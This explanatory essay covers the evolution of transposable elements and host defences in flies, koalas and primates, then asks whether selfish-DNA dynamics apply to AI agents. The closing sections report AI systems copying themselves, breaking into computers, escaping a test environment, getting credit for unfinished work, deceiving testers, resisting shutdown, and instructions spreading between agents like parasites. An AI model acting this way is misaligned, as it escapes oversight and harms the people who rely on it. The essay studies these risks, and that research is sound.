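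This way of spreading has filled much of the DNA of many species. Transposable elements and their remains make up about 45 percent of the human genome and 20 percent of the genome of the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*, according to Papameletiou, Czech Nicholson and colleagues (2026) in *Lifestyles of Gypsy-family transposons shape their regulatory mechanisms*. In *Rapid emergence of non-autonomous elements may stop P-element invasions*, Beaumont, Selvaraju and colleagues (2025) give a range for this share of the genome from 3 percent in yeast to 78 percent in Antarctic krill.

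### Two ways to move

DNA transposons encode an enzyme called transposase, which cuts the element out of the DNA and pastes it somewhere else. The number of copies rises when the cell repairs the gap using a matching stretch of DNA that still contains the element. Retrotransposons spread by making copies through RNA. The cell transcribes the element into RNA, an enzyme turns the RNA back into DNA, and this DNA inserts at a new site while the original stays where it was. Endogenous retroviruses, which make up about 8 percent of the human genome, are retrotransposons descended from viruses that infected the germline.

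Many transposon copies have lost the gene for transposase but kept the ends that it recognises, so they can still move if a complete copy supplies the enzyme. Barbara McClintock discovered the first such pair in maize. The incomplete copies exploit the complete ones, much as the defective poliovirus DI PV1 exploits the normal virus.

In 1980, Ford Doolittle and Carmen Sapienza argued in *Nature* that a sequence able to copy itself within a genome can persist without helping the organism, so its abundance is no evidence of a function. Biologists had tended to assume that DNA this abundant must do something for the organism. Leslie Orgel and Francis Crick made the same argument in a companion paper, where they compared such DNA to a parasite that does its host little harm. They also expected hosts to find a use for some of it occasionally.

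### How many copies accumulate

In 1983, Brian and Deborah Charlesworth published a model of how the number of copies changes. Suppose that flies carry an average of *n* copies of an element. Each copy produces *u* new copies per generation, excision removes a fraction *v* of them, and each copy lowers a fly's fitness by a fraction *s*. If the copies are scattered at random among the flies, selection also removes a fraction *s* of them, and the average changes by about

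Δ*n* = *n*(*u* − *v* − *s*)

The element spreads when *u* is greater than *v* + *s*. An element that adds 15 percent more copies per generation can therefore spread even if each copy lowers fitness by 10 percent.

*The Transposition Rate Has Little Influence on the Plateauing Level* estimated *u*, the transposition rate per copy per generation, for the P element, a DNA transposon, in laboratory populations of the fly *Drosophila simulans*. The rate was 0.051 in the cold and 0.154 in the heat. Without excision or selection, one copy would grow to 20 copies in about 60 generations in the cold and about 21 generations in the heat.

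With constant rates, the number of copies either falls to zero or grows without limit. It can level off if each additional copy does more harm than the last. If selection removes a fraction *tn* of the copies instead of a fixed fraction *s*, the number settles at

*n* = (*u* − *v*)/*t*

With *u* − *v* at 0.15 and *t* at 0.0075, this gives 20 copies. But in this version, a fly's fitness relative to a fly without the element is *e*^(−*tn*²/2), which is only 22 percent for 20 copies. If *u* − *v* were 0.0001, selection could hold the element at 20 copies while lowering fitness by just 0.1 percent. Selection against insertions can thus contain a slow element with little loss of fitness, but a fast one would ruin the population. To stop a fast element without such losses, the genome has to reduce *u*.

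### How cells silence an element

Cells reduce *u* mainly by blocking transcription of the elements. They attach methyl groups to the DNA, or to the histone proteins it winds around, and pack the DNA tightly. An element that isn't transcribed makes no transposase and no RNA to turn back into DNA. The same marks would switch off a useful gene, so the cell needs a way to direct them to the right sequences.

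One guide is a class of short RNAs called piRNAs, which are 23 to 29 letters long in flies and work mainly in the germline and the cells around it. Many come from regions of the genome called piRNA clusters. In the usual account, a cluster acts as a trap for a new element:

1. The element inserts copies around the genome until one happens to land in a cluster.
2. The cell transcribes the cluster and chops the RNA into piRNAs. Some are antisense, meaning that their letters pair with those of the element's own RNA.
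3. PIWI proteins carry these piRNAs to the element's RNA and cut it. The pieces become more piRNAs, which help to cut more RNA from the cluster and the element.
4. Some PIWI proteins enter the nucleus, where their piRNAs guide silencing marks to copies of the element throughout the genome.

Offspring inherit the copy in the trap with the rest of their DNA, so it serves as a memory of the invader. Mothers also put piRNAs into their eggs, so the next generation starts out protected. *piRNA Defense Against Endogenous Retroviruses* compares this to CRISPR, which lets bacteria keep pieces of DNA from viruses that have attacked them. But the memory can fade, and *The evolutionary arms race between transposable elements and piRNAs in Drosophila melanogaster* reports that fly strains quickly lose much of their piRNA targeting of elements that have become inactive.

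If traps make up 3 percent of the genome and insertions land at random, the first hit comes after 33 insertions on average. The chance that 20 insertions all miss is 54 percent, and the chance that 100 all miss is 5 percent. A faster element hits a trap sooner, but after about the same number of insertions. In the simulations of *Dynamics of Transposable Element Invasions with piRNA Clusters*, the size of the traps had the largest effect on how many copies accumulated. The *D. simulans* experiment was consistent with this, since a threefold difference in *u* had little effect on the number of copies at which the P element stopped. Under the model where selection alone limits the element, that number should also have roughly tripled.

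Mammals have a second guide in the KRAB zinc-finger proteins. Each "finger" typically recognises about three letters of DNA, so a chain of a dozen or more can pick out one family of elements (Bruno 2026, *From Defenders to Hosts*). The KRAB part of the protein usually attracts another protein, KAP1, which brings in the enzymes that add silencing marks. Mammalian genomes have a few hundred genes for these proteins on average. The memory is stored in the sequence of the defence gene itself, so changing it takes mutation and selection over many generations, whereas a trap can acquire a new element in a single jump.

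*Spotting the enemy within* describes a proposal that piRNAs silence a new element first and zinc-finger proteins take over later. Eventually the element accumulates so many mutations that the proteins no longer recognise it, but by then it can no longer move.

### The P element in wild and laboratory flies

*D. melanogaster* reached the Americas about 200 years ago and encountered *Drosophila willistoni*, a fly native to South and Central America. The P element passed from *D. willistoni* to *D. melanogaster* and spread through its new host species between 1950 and 1980, according to *Spatiotemporal Tracking of Three Novel Transposable Element Invasions in Drosophila melanogaster* (Pianezza, Scarpa and colleagues, 2025). Geneticists noticed it when they crossed wild males with females from old laboratory strains and many of the daughters had shrunken ovaries. The reverse cross produced normal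 daughters, because mothers that have the element protect their eggs with piRNAs.

Beaumont, Robert Kofler and their colleagues in Vienna repeated such an invasion under controlled conditions. They injected the P element into a strain of *D. melanogaster* that lacked it, used the descendants to start three populations of 250 flies, and followed them for about 100 generations. The number of copies stopped rising around generations 35 to 40 in all three populations, but the reason was not the same in each.

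| | Populations 1 and 3 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Copies per set of chromosomes | 20 to 26 | about 7 |
| piRNAs against the P element | Many from generations 25 to 40 | Almost none |
| Share of copies that were complete | 58% and 50% | 2% |
| Share of copies that may block movement | 0% and 5% | 37 to 61% |

Population 2 never silenced the element, and its flies were still making more P-element RNA at generation 100. But most copies had lost their middle section, and some of these probably make a broken protein that occupies the sites where transposase would bind. Beaumont and colleagues conclude that defective copies outcompeted the complete ones and so stopped the invasion. At least six of the 11 flies they sequenced from this population had no complete copy at all. The defective copies, the element's own cheaters, limited the damage to the flies. But they may also have kept the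 element from spreading to another species, since a population without complete copies can't pass on a working one.

Population 2 also raises a problem for the trap account, because it produced hardly any piRNAs even though at least one copy had landed in a trap. *Experimentally evolving Drosophila erecta populations* describes a worse outcome in another species. Two of three populations developed a piRNA defence, but the third didn't, even though the element had landed in traps, and its number of copies kept rising for more than 50 generations. A copy in a trap may therefore be only part of what starts the defence.

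### Invasions still under way

Invasions like the P element's have recently been common. Pianezza, Scarpa and colleagues looked for sequences present in recently caught flies but missing from older strains. They count 11 elements that have entered *D. melanogaster* in the past 200 years, or about one every 18 years, and estimate that these have enlarged its genome by about 1 percent. Biologists had previously estimated one invasion per species every several hundred thousand years.

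Several of these discoveries are recent. *Spoink, a LTR retrotransposon, invaded D. melanogaster populations in the 1990s* reported in 2024 that Spoink had arrived between 1983 and 1993. *Double trouble* then showed that Spoink and another retrotransposon, Shellder, had entered several related fly species within 50 years. Transib1, the last of the 11, came from *D. simulans* and appeared in France, Ukraine and North America around 2014. Two years later, it was in every population sampled.

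A twelfth invasion may still be going on. In *The ongoing invasion of the endogenous retrovirus Kuruka*, Pianezza, Saadain and colleagues (2026) found that the earliest samples with Kuruka were African flies caught in 2010. By 2020 and 2021 it was in all samples from the Americas and East Asia and about half of those from Europe, but in none from Australia. It probably came from *Drosophila erecta*, which has a single copy inside a large trap called *flamenco*. Two American strains of *D. melanogaster* caught in 2025 both made piRNAs against Kuruka, though only one had a copy in *flamenco*. The other may have made them from a copy at the end of an ordinary gene.

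*D. melanogaster* may not be typical of other species. People have carried it around the world, which gives it more opportunities to acquire transposable elements, and few other animals have such a long record of preserved strains.

Insertions can kill flies that inherit them from both parents. *Transposable elements contribute substantially to naturally occurring genetic lethality in Drosophila melanogaster* (Marion, Focht and colleagues, 2026) reports that 47 percent of 555 second chromosomes from wild North Carolina flies were lethal in double dose. In the gene *Nipped-A*, five of six lethal mutations were Transib1 insertions, and Transib1 and Kuruka were the most common elements among the lethal mutations identified. The researchers propose a cycle in which lethal mutations become common after each invasion, then decline as flies evolve to silence the element and selection removes the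 worst insertions. This is plausible, but other common lethal mutations in the sample were deletions or changes of a single DNA letter. The flies were also collected over less than four years, which is too short to observe a cycle.

### A retrovirus entering the koala germline

Koala retrovirus exists both as an infectious virus and as insertions that koalas inherit. It is spreading from north to south. *Multi-generational koala pedigree analysis reveals rapid changes in heritable provirus load* (Neumann, Tarlinton and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 72 inherited insertions per koala in Queensland and 73 in New South Wales, but only 8 in Victoria.

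In 55 sets of two parents and one offspring from zoos, they also found 21 retroviral insertions that neither parent had, nearly all from koala retrovirus. Another 714 insertions no longer occur in the living zoo population. Most of these had each been in only one animal, which didn't pass them on, so chance may account for many of the losses. Selection probably removed others, including one in *BCL2L1*, a relative of the gene for BCL-2, the protein that helps lymphoma cells avoid apoptosis. All four koalas that carried this insertion died of leukaemia.

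The date the virus first entered the germline is uncertain. Earlier estimates ranged from 22,000 to 50,000 years ago. Neumann and colleagues now put the upper limit at 312,000 years, citing a lower mutation rate that they measured in koalas. That rate alone would raise the old upper limit only to about 62,000 years, so most of the difference must come from other parts of the calculation.

Koalas also show how a genome might acquire a memory of a new virus. *Evolution of KoRV-A transcriptional silencing in wild koalas* (Yu et al., 2025) compared animals on the two sides of the Brisbane River. South of the river, the germline cuts viral RNA into piRNAs, but nearly all of them have the same sequence as the viral RNA and can't pair with it, so the virus stays active. As *An introduction to PIWI-interacting RNAs (piRNAs)* explains, a lasting response requires an antisense transcript from a copy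 of the virus that has inserted into the genome.

Some koalas north of the river have such a copy near the end of the gene *MAP4K4*. It faces the opposite way from the gene, so when the cell transcribes *MAP4K4*, it also reads the virus backwards and produces antisense RNA. The cell turns this RNA into piRNAs that guide silencing marks to other copies of the virus. *The piRNA pathway response to retroviral invasion in wild koalas* reports that viral activity in the testis was about ten times lower in the northern animals.

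Most insertions occur in very few koalas, but 25 of 83 northern animals had this one, which suggests that selection is spreading it. The evidence that it protects koalas is weaker. Chappell, Blyton and colleagues (2025) note in *Adaptive evolution of koala retrovirus transcription silencing* that the tenfold difference comes from six males and that the insertion did not reduce viral activity in the liver. Northern koalas had 20 percent fewer insertions overall, but the two populations compared may differ in other ways. Nobody yet knows whether animals with the *MAP4K4* insertion get less cancer or infectious disease.

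### ZNF91, ZNF93 and the elements they bind

Jacobs, Greenberg and colleagues (2014), in *An evolutionary arms race between KRAB zinc-finger genes*, studied a much older conflict using mouse cells that contained a copy of human chromosome 11 but none of the zinc-finger proteins specific to primates. Elements that are silent in human cells became active, including 51 percent of the SVA family and 93 percent of the youngest human L1 family. Adding the human version of one of the missing proteins, ZNF91, silenced the SVAs again but not the L1s.

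SVAs first appeared in apes 18 to 25 million years ago. To find out when ZNF91 began to recognise them, the researchers rebuilt earlier versions of the protein and tested each on a gene attached to an SVA. Human ZNF91 reduced the gene's activity to 16 percent of normal, and the version from the common ancestor of humans and gorillas worked about as well. The version from the common ancestor of humans and orangutans reduced it only to about 80 percent, and macaque ZNF91 had no effect. The protein gained seven zinc fingers between the times of these two ancestors, 8 to 12 million years ago.

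ZNF93 binds a stretch of 129 letters near the start of older L1 elements. Some L1s lost this stretch, and Jacobs and colleagues estimate that the family without it is about 12.5 million years old and the corresponding family with it 15.8 million. All L1s still active in humans belong to lineages that lack it. When the researchers put the 129 letters back into a modern L1, it jumped 1.76 times as often as before, although the margin of error was wide. With ZNF93 present, it jumped only 24 percent as often as an ordinary L1. The deletion may therefore have made L1 itself less active, but it benefited L1 once ZNF93 could bind the stretch.

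### Is it an arms race?

In an arms race between hosts and transposable elements, a change on one side repeatedly favours a counter-change on the other. Hosts and elements could also reach a stalemate in which both persist, the elements could decay once the host has silenced them, or the host could put them to use. These histories should leave different traces in DNA.

| History | Expected traces |
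|---|---|
| Arms race | Elements repeatedly lose or change the sites that defences recognise, and new versions of defence genes replace old ones |
| Stalemate | Old variants of defence genes persist side by side, and elements keep making new insertions |
| Decay | Copies fill up with deletions and broken genes, and protein-changing mutations are as common as silent ones |
| Host use | Protein-changing mutations are rarer than silent ones, and the same copy persists at the same site in many species |

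L1 and ZNF93 best fit the description of an arms race. ZNF93 changed 12 to 18 million years ago, and L1 lost the site where ZNF93 binds at about the same time. But this is only one round of adaptation and response, and Jacobs and colleagues found no new zinc-finger protein that targets the altered L1. They tested 14 proteins, and none affected the start of modern L1, though others may.

SVA looks more like a stalemate because it still makes new insertions in the human germline, although this evidence does not come from old variants of ZNF91. *Mini-heterochromatin domains constrain the cis-regulatory impact of SVA transposons* found that ZNF91 keeps SVAs from disturbing nearby genes in developing brain cells, and suggests that this may help SVA to spread by making its insertions less harmful. Selection acts only weakly to remove insertions that do little harm, or to favour a stronger defence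 against them.

In flies, the proteins that make and use piRNAs evolve unusually fast. Blumenstiel, Kingan and colleagues (2025), in *Nested likelihood-ratio testing of the nonsynonymous:synonymous ratio*, reasoned that in a simple arms race these proteins should adapt fastest in species with the most transposable elements. They compared protein-changing and silent differences in 31 piRNA genes, taking account of variation within each species. In *D. melanogaster*, the ratio of protein-changing to silent differences was 2.9 times as high in piRNA genes as in other genes. In two species with more transposable elements, the ratio was only about twice as high in piRNA genes as in other genes. A recent influx of new elements into *D. melanogaster* could explain this result, and so could the piRNA system's other functions, such as silencing the old driver *Stellate*.

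*The birth of piRNAs* raises a more basic objection. An arms race explains why piRNA sequences have to change, but not why the proteins do, because transposable elements, unlike viruses, can't counteract those proteins. Wang, Barbash and Kelleher (2020), in *Adaptive evolution among cytoplasmic piRNA proteins leads to decreased genomic auto-immunity*, tested another explanation by comparing versions of the proteins from two fly species. Their results suggest that selection has favoured proteins that less often silence the fly's own genes by mistake. Fast evolution of a defence gene is therefore weak evidence of an arms race unless an element shows a matching change.

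Once a host has silenced an element, the element usually decays. Flies contain degraded fragments of elements that invaded long ago, mostly close to the centromeres and at the same sites in nearly every fly. Copies from recent invasions are nearly intact, and each occurs in few flies. An element can avoid this decay by moving to a species that has no defence against it. In flies, then, what is called an "arms race" is often a series of separate invasions, most of which end in silencing and decay.

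Hosts have also put some old elements to use. The placenta of mammals depends on syncytin genes, which came from retroviruses, and on *PEG10*, which came from a related retrotransposon. *Evolutionary dynamics of polymorphic endogenous retrovirus insertions across wild house mouse populations* describes *Fv4*, a former retroviral gene that protects mice against leukaemia viruses. Korean mice acquired it by interbreeding with neighbouring populations, and selection then spread it among them. Bruno notes that selection still preserves many defensive zinc-finger proteins whose targets can no longer move, perhaps because the proteins now help to control nearby genes.

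An element's present use doesn't show that it spread because it was useful. The ancestors of the syncytins were viruses that infected the germline, and the genome contains many insertions of similar origin with no known function. Their ability to copy themselves is enough to explain why they are there, as the two 1980 papers argued.

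## Whether the biological precedent applies to populations of AI agents

A stretch of DNA can become common merely because it copies itself, and nothing in that argument depends on DNA. Some researchers therefore expect cheaters to evolve among AI agents, programs in which an AI model plans and carries out tasks with little supervision. A developer can run thousands of copies of an agent at once, and the copies may share files, computing time and work. The argument from biology has four steps:

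1. Things that copy themselves evolve by natural selection if their copies inherit their differences.
2. In populations that evolve this way, cheaters arise and spread unless something suppresses them.
3. AI agents will form such populations.
4. AI agents will therefore need something that suppresses cheaters, as bodies and genomes do.

### Natural selection without genes

Dan Hendrycks's *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) applies the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection to AI: variation, inheritance and differences in how fast variants spread. Web browsers meet all three. Google Chrome gained features that users wanted, Internet Explorer lost its users, and Microsoft eventually built a new browser on the technology behind Chrome. Chrome's design became more common because people copied it, even though browsers don't have offspring.

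Hendrycks also points to the Price equation, which describes how the average value of any trait changes in a population:

*w̄* Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w* Δ*z*)

Here *z* is the value of the trait in each member, *w* is the number of copies that the member leaves, and a bar marks an average. Cov(*w*, *z*) is the effect of selection, which is positive if members with more of the trait leave more copies. E(*w* Δ*z*) is the effect of differences between members and their own copies. Neither term refers to genes or organisms. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* uses simulations to argue that selection can change even a population whose members never reproduce.

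In *The Selfish Machine?*, their 2025 reply to Hendrycks, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI can meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, but they think these conditions are too weak to predict what will evolve. Like Germain in his work on tumours, they use Godfrey-Smith's distinction between full and marginal cases of natural selection. Most computer viruses, for example, copy themselves but don't mutate, so selection has no new variation to act on. AI agents might likewise meet the conditions without evolving to be selfish.

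### Parasites in Tierra

Cheaters have evolved in software as well as in microbes. In *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, written more than 30 years ago, the biologist Thomas Ray described a program of 80 instructions that only copied itself. He put it into Tierra, a simulated computer with memory for about 60,000 instructions, and let its descendants compete for memory and processor time. Occasionally, a random bit in their code flipped.

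Tierra's programs used short patterns to mark places in their own code. In one mutant, a single flipped bit turned the marker for the copying routine into the marker for the end of the program. The mutant therefore measured itself as 45 instructions long and copied only those, so its offspring had no copying routine. Tierra let programs run each other's code, so the offspring multiplied by using the copying routines of their 80-instruction neighbours.

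Programs of 79 instructions that resisted this parasite then evolved, followed by a 51-instruction parasite that could live alongside them. Ray also found hyper-parasites, which captured the processor of any parasite that ran their code and used it to copy themselves. The hyper-parasites drove the parasites extinct, leaving a population of close relatives in which cooperation evolved. The cooperators, programs of 61 instructions, could copy themselves only beside similar programs, because each relied on its neighbour to pass control back to it. Finally, programs of 27 instructions appeared between the cooperators and intercepted control as it passed.

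The 45-instruction program is a parasite but not quite a cheater as Ghoul, Griffin and West define the term, because its hosts' copying routine served only the hosts. The 27-instruction programs fit the definition better because they exploited help that neighbours gave each other. They also invaded a nearly uniform population, which supports the point that relatedness does not protect a population against a newcomer that lacks the cooperative trait.

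*Nothing in evolution makes sense except in the light of parasitism* (2021) reports a similar result in another digital system, where programs copy other programs instead of themselves. Short parasites appeared almost immediately and spread because copying them took less time. In models of early life, such parasites drive the population extinct unless compartments or spatial patterns keep them away from some of the replicators.

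Tierra's rules made parasitism easy, however. Programs could run each other's code, and Ray studied in detail only communities in which the system favoured small programs, which gave parasites an advantage. The parasites did not ruin these communities, because when hosts became scarce, parasites could no longer find a copying routine and died, and the hosts recovered. Ray also started a community with 20 sizes of host, and only eight sizes remained after 30 million instructions. When he repeated the run with a parasite, 16 sizes remained, including the parasite. Tierra is therefore good evidence that exploitation arises easily where programs copy themselves freely, but weaker evidence that it destroys the programs being exploited.

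### Breeders and ecosystems

People choose which AI models to train, release and run, whereas nobody chose which programs survived in Tierra. Hendrycks expects competition between companies and between armed forces to override their good intentions. For example, one company may tell its agent never to break the law, while a rival tells its agent only to avoid getting caught. The rival's agent has more options, and if it earns more money, other companies will copy it. Dishonest agents could become common this way even if nobody wanted them to and the agents did not intend to spread.

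In *Evolvable AI* (*PNAS*, April 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish two kinds of AI evolution. In breeder scenarios, people decide what counts as success and control which systems get copied. In ecosystem scenarios, selection arises from an open environment and human control weakens. Müller and colleagues expect cheating, parasitism and deception mainly in ecosystems, and cite decades of experiments with digital organisms.

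Boudry and Friederich make nearly the same distinction between "domesticated" and "feral". An animal is domesticated if people control its reproduction and feral if it escapes that control. People have bred many dogs to be meek and obedient, often by killing those that attacked humans, so selection made these dogs less selfish towards their owners. Other breeds are dangerous because breeders wanted fighting dogs. On this view, the traits that spread depend on what the breeders want, so a domesticated AI system may still be a weapon.

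Competition among developers need not make a product more dangerous. Boudry and Friederich point out that flying became safer while airlines competed, because passengers and regulators demanded safety. They admit that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft, since it has many more uses and AI developers understand their systems less well than aircraft makers understand theirs.

Müller and colleagues object that the comparison with farm animals is too reassuring. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, explains that farmers selected for traits that didn't help animals escape control. AI developers select for intelligence, which might help AI systems escape it. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, answers that chess programs have become far better at chess than any human without becoming harder to control. This is weak evidence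 about agents because, as he and Friederich point out, a chess program has no information about its own situation or the people who run it.

A second dispute concerns models whose developers publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Anyone can then copy and alter the model, and Müller and colleagues think this is more like evolution in an ecosystem than breeding on a farm. Users may favour versions that hold people's attention or evade filters, even if the original developer selected for obedience. Boudry replies that this is still selective breeding, even if thousands of people do it independently. Medieval farmers produced many kinds of crop without any central plan, and differences in what breeders want should make it less likely that all AI systems evolve towards the same selfish type.

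Boudry is right that a crowd of users differs from blind selection. But people with different aims can favour the same trait if it makes an agent cheaper or more popular, and they may not notice that they are selecting for it. Control over reproduction can also be partial. Boudry and Friederich give the example of house cats, most of which choose their own mates.

### The July 2026 exchange

In a commentary in *PNAS*, Boudry argued that Müller and colleagues had overstated how close AI is to dangerous evolution. They answered on 2 July in *Reply to Boudry* that uncertainty about the timing is no reason to wait, since nobody can rule out the collapse of society. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry objected that such reasoning accounts for a technology's dangers but not its benefits, and he blamed it for the harm done by opposition to nuclear power and genetically modified crops.

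The reply also argued that breeding itself can go wrong, because developers increasingly judge complex systems by their behaviour and so may miss rare failures. Suppose an agent fails disastrously once in a million tasks. Testers who run 100,000 tests have a 90 percent chance of seeing no failure, but the agent will fail about 1,000 times in a billion tasks after release. Boudry concedes the risk but notes that dog breeders also worked for millennia without understanding genetics. But their ignorance mattered less because one bad dog could do only limited damage, while a faulty model may run in millions of places at once.

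Evidence on whether AI agents can copy themselves has changed quickly. According to *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, an article in The Brighter Side of News, the April paper said that no known agent could fully copy itself. By July, Müller and colleagues were citing a 2025 paper by Pan and colleagues in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly asked, and a 2026 paper by Air and colleagues in which models broke into other computers and copied themselves there. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that this ability did not evolve, but think it could allow an ecosystem to start.

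A reader commenting on Boudry's essay brought up a related incident, in which OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Such an escape shows that human control can fail. Evolution would also require the escaped agents to leave lasting copies that differ in how well they spread.

Both sides agree that blind selection among self-copying agents would be dangerous and that people should not release such agents. Boudry thinks some will probably go feral eventually, through accident or malice. He expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with obedient AI helping to hunt down feral AI. Müller and colleagues consider catastrophe less likely if people control selection as breeders do. The two sides disagree mainly about how close we are to an ecosystem of self-copying agents and how much damage it would do.

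Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose to settle part of this by checking whether a particular system has five properties:

- Agents can copy themselves or start new agents.
- Their instructions, memories, tools or code persist and pass to other agents.
- Something changes this material, such as rewriting, merging or further training.
- Rewards, tests, popularity or the ability to evade removal affect which versions last.
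- Agents can act on the outside world, for example through a browser or rented computers.

Each of these already exists somewhere. It is more useful to ask whether they occur together, for long enough and without people choosing the survivors, than to ask whether AI in general is domesticated.

### Three differences in how AI inherits

Software copies itself far more accurately than cells do. Boudry and Friederich cite an error rate of at most about one in 10 billion DNA letters each time a cell with a nucleus copies its genome. A human cell has about 6 billion letters, so at that rate up to about 45 percent of cell divisions could introduce a new mutation. A computer can check a copied file against the original and discard the copy if a single bit differs, so a million copies of a model may contain no mutants. The copying errors that start many tumours therefore have almost no counterpart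 in software, although a fault in the original will be in every copy.

Agents with identical weights still differ in their instructions, memories and tools, and they can change these while they work. So, unlike animals, they can also pass on what they have learned. If an agent finds a way to get credit for unfinished work and records it in a shared memory, other agents can use it the same day. Developers may also train the next model on records of what the agent did. Rana and Singh describe an agent that revised its own instructions, skills and memory during a single run. Corrections can spread in the same ways, so this kind of inheritance speeds up evolution without favouring cheaters in particular.

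Agents can also acquire traits from unrelated systems. *The evolution of AI*, published by Open Forum, compares this to bacteria that become resistant to an antibiotic by taking up genes from another lineage. A language model might identify an ability it lacks and find code that provides it, without needing a chance mutation.

Boudry and Friederich instead argue that such borrowing weakens natural selection, because lines of descent become tangled when systems share improvements freely. This is reasonable for selection on whole agents, since rivals can quickly copy what made an agent successful. But the P element spread through *Drosophila melanogaster* after crossing from another species, which shows that movement between lineages can help a selfish genetic element even as it blurs the lineages. Borrowing may therefore make selfish agents less likely but selfish pieces of code or text more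 likely.

### Repair and reasoning

Developers can save a version of an agent, inspect later versions and restore the old one, which no body can do with its cells. In the Price equation, such repairs belong to the term E(*w* Δ*z*), and they can cancel the effect of selection. Suppose selfish agents leave 20 percent more copies than others, and developers find and repair a tenth of the selfish copies in each round. Selfish agents then settle at 40 percent of the population. If developers repair more than a sixth of the selfish copies in each round, selfish agents disappear, even though they still have an advantage in copying.

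This calculation assumes that selfish agents are equally easy to find in every round. If some are better at passing inspection, they will make up a growing share of the selfish agents that remain. Developers also can't restore copies that other people have downloaded and run on their own machines.

A more basic difference is that an AI agent might defect because it reasons that defection would serve its goal. Cells and genes can't do this, so biologists need selection to explain why cheating becomes common. Many AI researchers instead worry about instrumental convergence, the idea that staying in operation and gathering resources help with almost any goal. For example, a machine can't fetch coffee if someone has switched it off.

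Boudry and Friederich set this argument aside in their paper, and Boudry elsewhere calls it speculative. They do consider an agent that hides selfish aims from the people who select it, but object that it must already have had those aims. A Darwinian explanation would need selfishness to build up over many generations while developers failed to respond. This is a fair reply to a claim about evolution, but it doesn't address the risk from an agent that acquires a harmful aim in training or reasons its way to defection. Boudry and Friederich say they don't rule out other disasters caused by deception.

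Boudry has since argued that language models only appear to deceive, because they imitate human writing and their own spread doesn't depend on fooling anyone. This may often be true after release, but developers discard or retrain models that look unsafe in tests before release, so a version's survival can depend on how safe it looks to them. A false report can also mislead another agent even if its source had no interest in deceiving.

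Defection by reasoning could also spread differently from cancer. A tumour starts with one cell, whose descendants need time to multiply, but a thousand agents with the same weights and similar instructions might all decide to defect on the same day. They might instead cooperate like clones. Finding out would require experiments on copied agents, because there is no biological example of a cell that reasons.

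### What would be the gene, the cell and the whole?

To compare AI agents with cancer or selfish DNA, one has to decide which parts correspond. The most natural choices all fit imperfectly.

| In biology | Candidate among AI agents | Where the match is poor |
|---|---|---|
| Genome | A model's weights | Developers usually copy the weights, not the running agent |
| Gene or transposable element | An instruction, memory or tool | Agents can pass it to unrelated agents, or delete it |
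| Cell | One running copy of an agent | It can stop and later restart from a saved file |
| Whole | Agents on a shared project, a company with its agents, or humans and AI together | None of these clearly has offspring |

Suppose ten agents share a project and one leaves the hard work to the others. That agent burdens the group, as a worn-out muscle cell burdens the body, but it is a cheater in the biological sense only if avoiding the work leads to more copies of it. This could happen if the software that manages the project runs more copies of whichever agent finishes soonest. Many failures of AI agents are harmful but don't lead to more copies of the agent, so natural selection would not make them more common.

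Finding a counterpart to the body is harder. Bodies evolved defences against cancer because those with better defences left more offspring. A group of agents usually breaks up when its task ends, so it has no descendants to inherit a better defence unless people reuse the group's design. Companies last longer. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey (2026) notes that they vary and compete but don't normally reproduce, and suggests AI could change this. If an AI system held a company's routines and knowledge, and someone copied it and set it up elsewhere with new staff, the new company would resemble its parent.

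Hendrycks's argument does not require AI agents to form a cooperative whole, because by selfish AI he means systems that spread at the expense of humans. Agents could cooperate perfectly with one another and still be selfish in this sense, much as the cells of a tapeworm cooperate in exploiting its host. The process he describes therefore resembles competition between species more than cancer. Cancer and selfish genetic elements are closer precedents for agents that exploit other agents in the same group.

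### Instructions that spread between agents

The closest match to a selfish genetic element may be a piece of text. Agents read messages, shared documents and stored memories, and they sometimes treat what they read as an instruction. An instruction that leads agents to pass it on can spread through a group without helping with the group's task. Like a transposable element, it relies on its host's machinery for copying. It spreads as long as each agent that takes it up passes it to more than one other agent on average. At an average of 1.5, one affected agent would lead to about 58 new ones in the tenth round, if enough unaffected agents remained.

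A group of identical agents would be especially vulnerable, since text that works on one will probably work on the rest. The P element similarly entered a species that had no piRNAs against it. Because the text can move to new agents at any time, it can keep spreading even if it ruins the agents it has already passed through. A meiotic driver can't do this, because it depends on its carriers having offspring.

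Text may also evolve more easily than ordinary computer viruses. Ray observed that almost any random change to normal machine code breaks the program, which is one reason he designed a special language for Tierra. A language model can reword an instruction without changing its meaning, so many variants would still work. The variants that agents pass on most often would become more common. Rana and Singh include instructions and memories among the things agents can inherit, but give no example of an instruction that selection made better at spreading.

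How well the biological terms fit depends on where the instruction came from. If an attacker wrote it, it resembles a virus entering from outside, but if it began as one agent's ordinary note to other agents and changed as they repeated it, it is closer to a selfish part of the system.

### Could humans and AI become one whole?

Rainey and Hochberg (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, argue that as people and AI come to depend on each other, selection could begin to act on the two as a unit. They see early signs of this in AI's influence on people's choice of partners and careers, and in people's growing reliance on it for memory and decisions. Their model is the complex cell, which began as a partnership between two microbes. *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, describes a possible future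 in which humans supply energy and reproduction while AI handles information.

Dependence alone would not make humans and AI a new individual, because the combination must also have offspring that resemble it. In his earlier *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, Rainey, who co-wrote the study of bacterial mats that reproduced through their cheaters, describes a case in which every child receives an AI system derived from those its parents used. Families would then differ in their AI as well as their genes, and if some combinations led to more children, selection could act on the combination. In his 2026 paper, Rainey adds that AI lineages that reproduce by themselves might also form lasting partnerships with people. A central AI system that everyone uses would change how humans evolve, but it would not create a new individual, because the combination would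 have no offspring.

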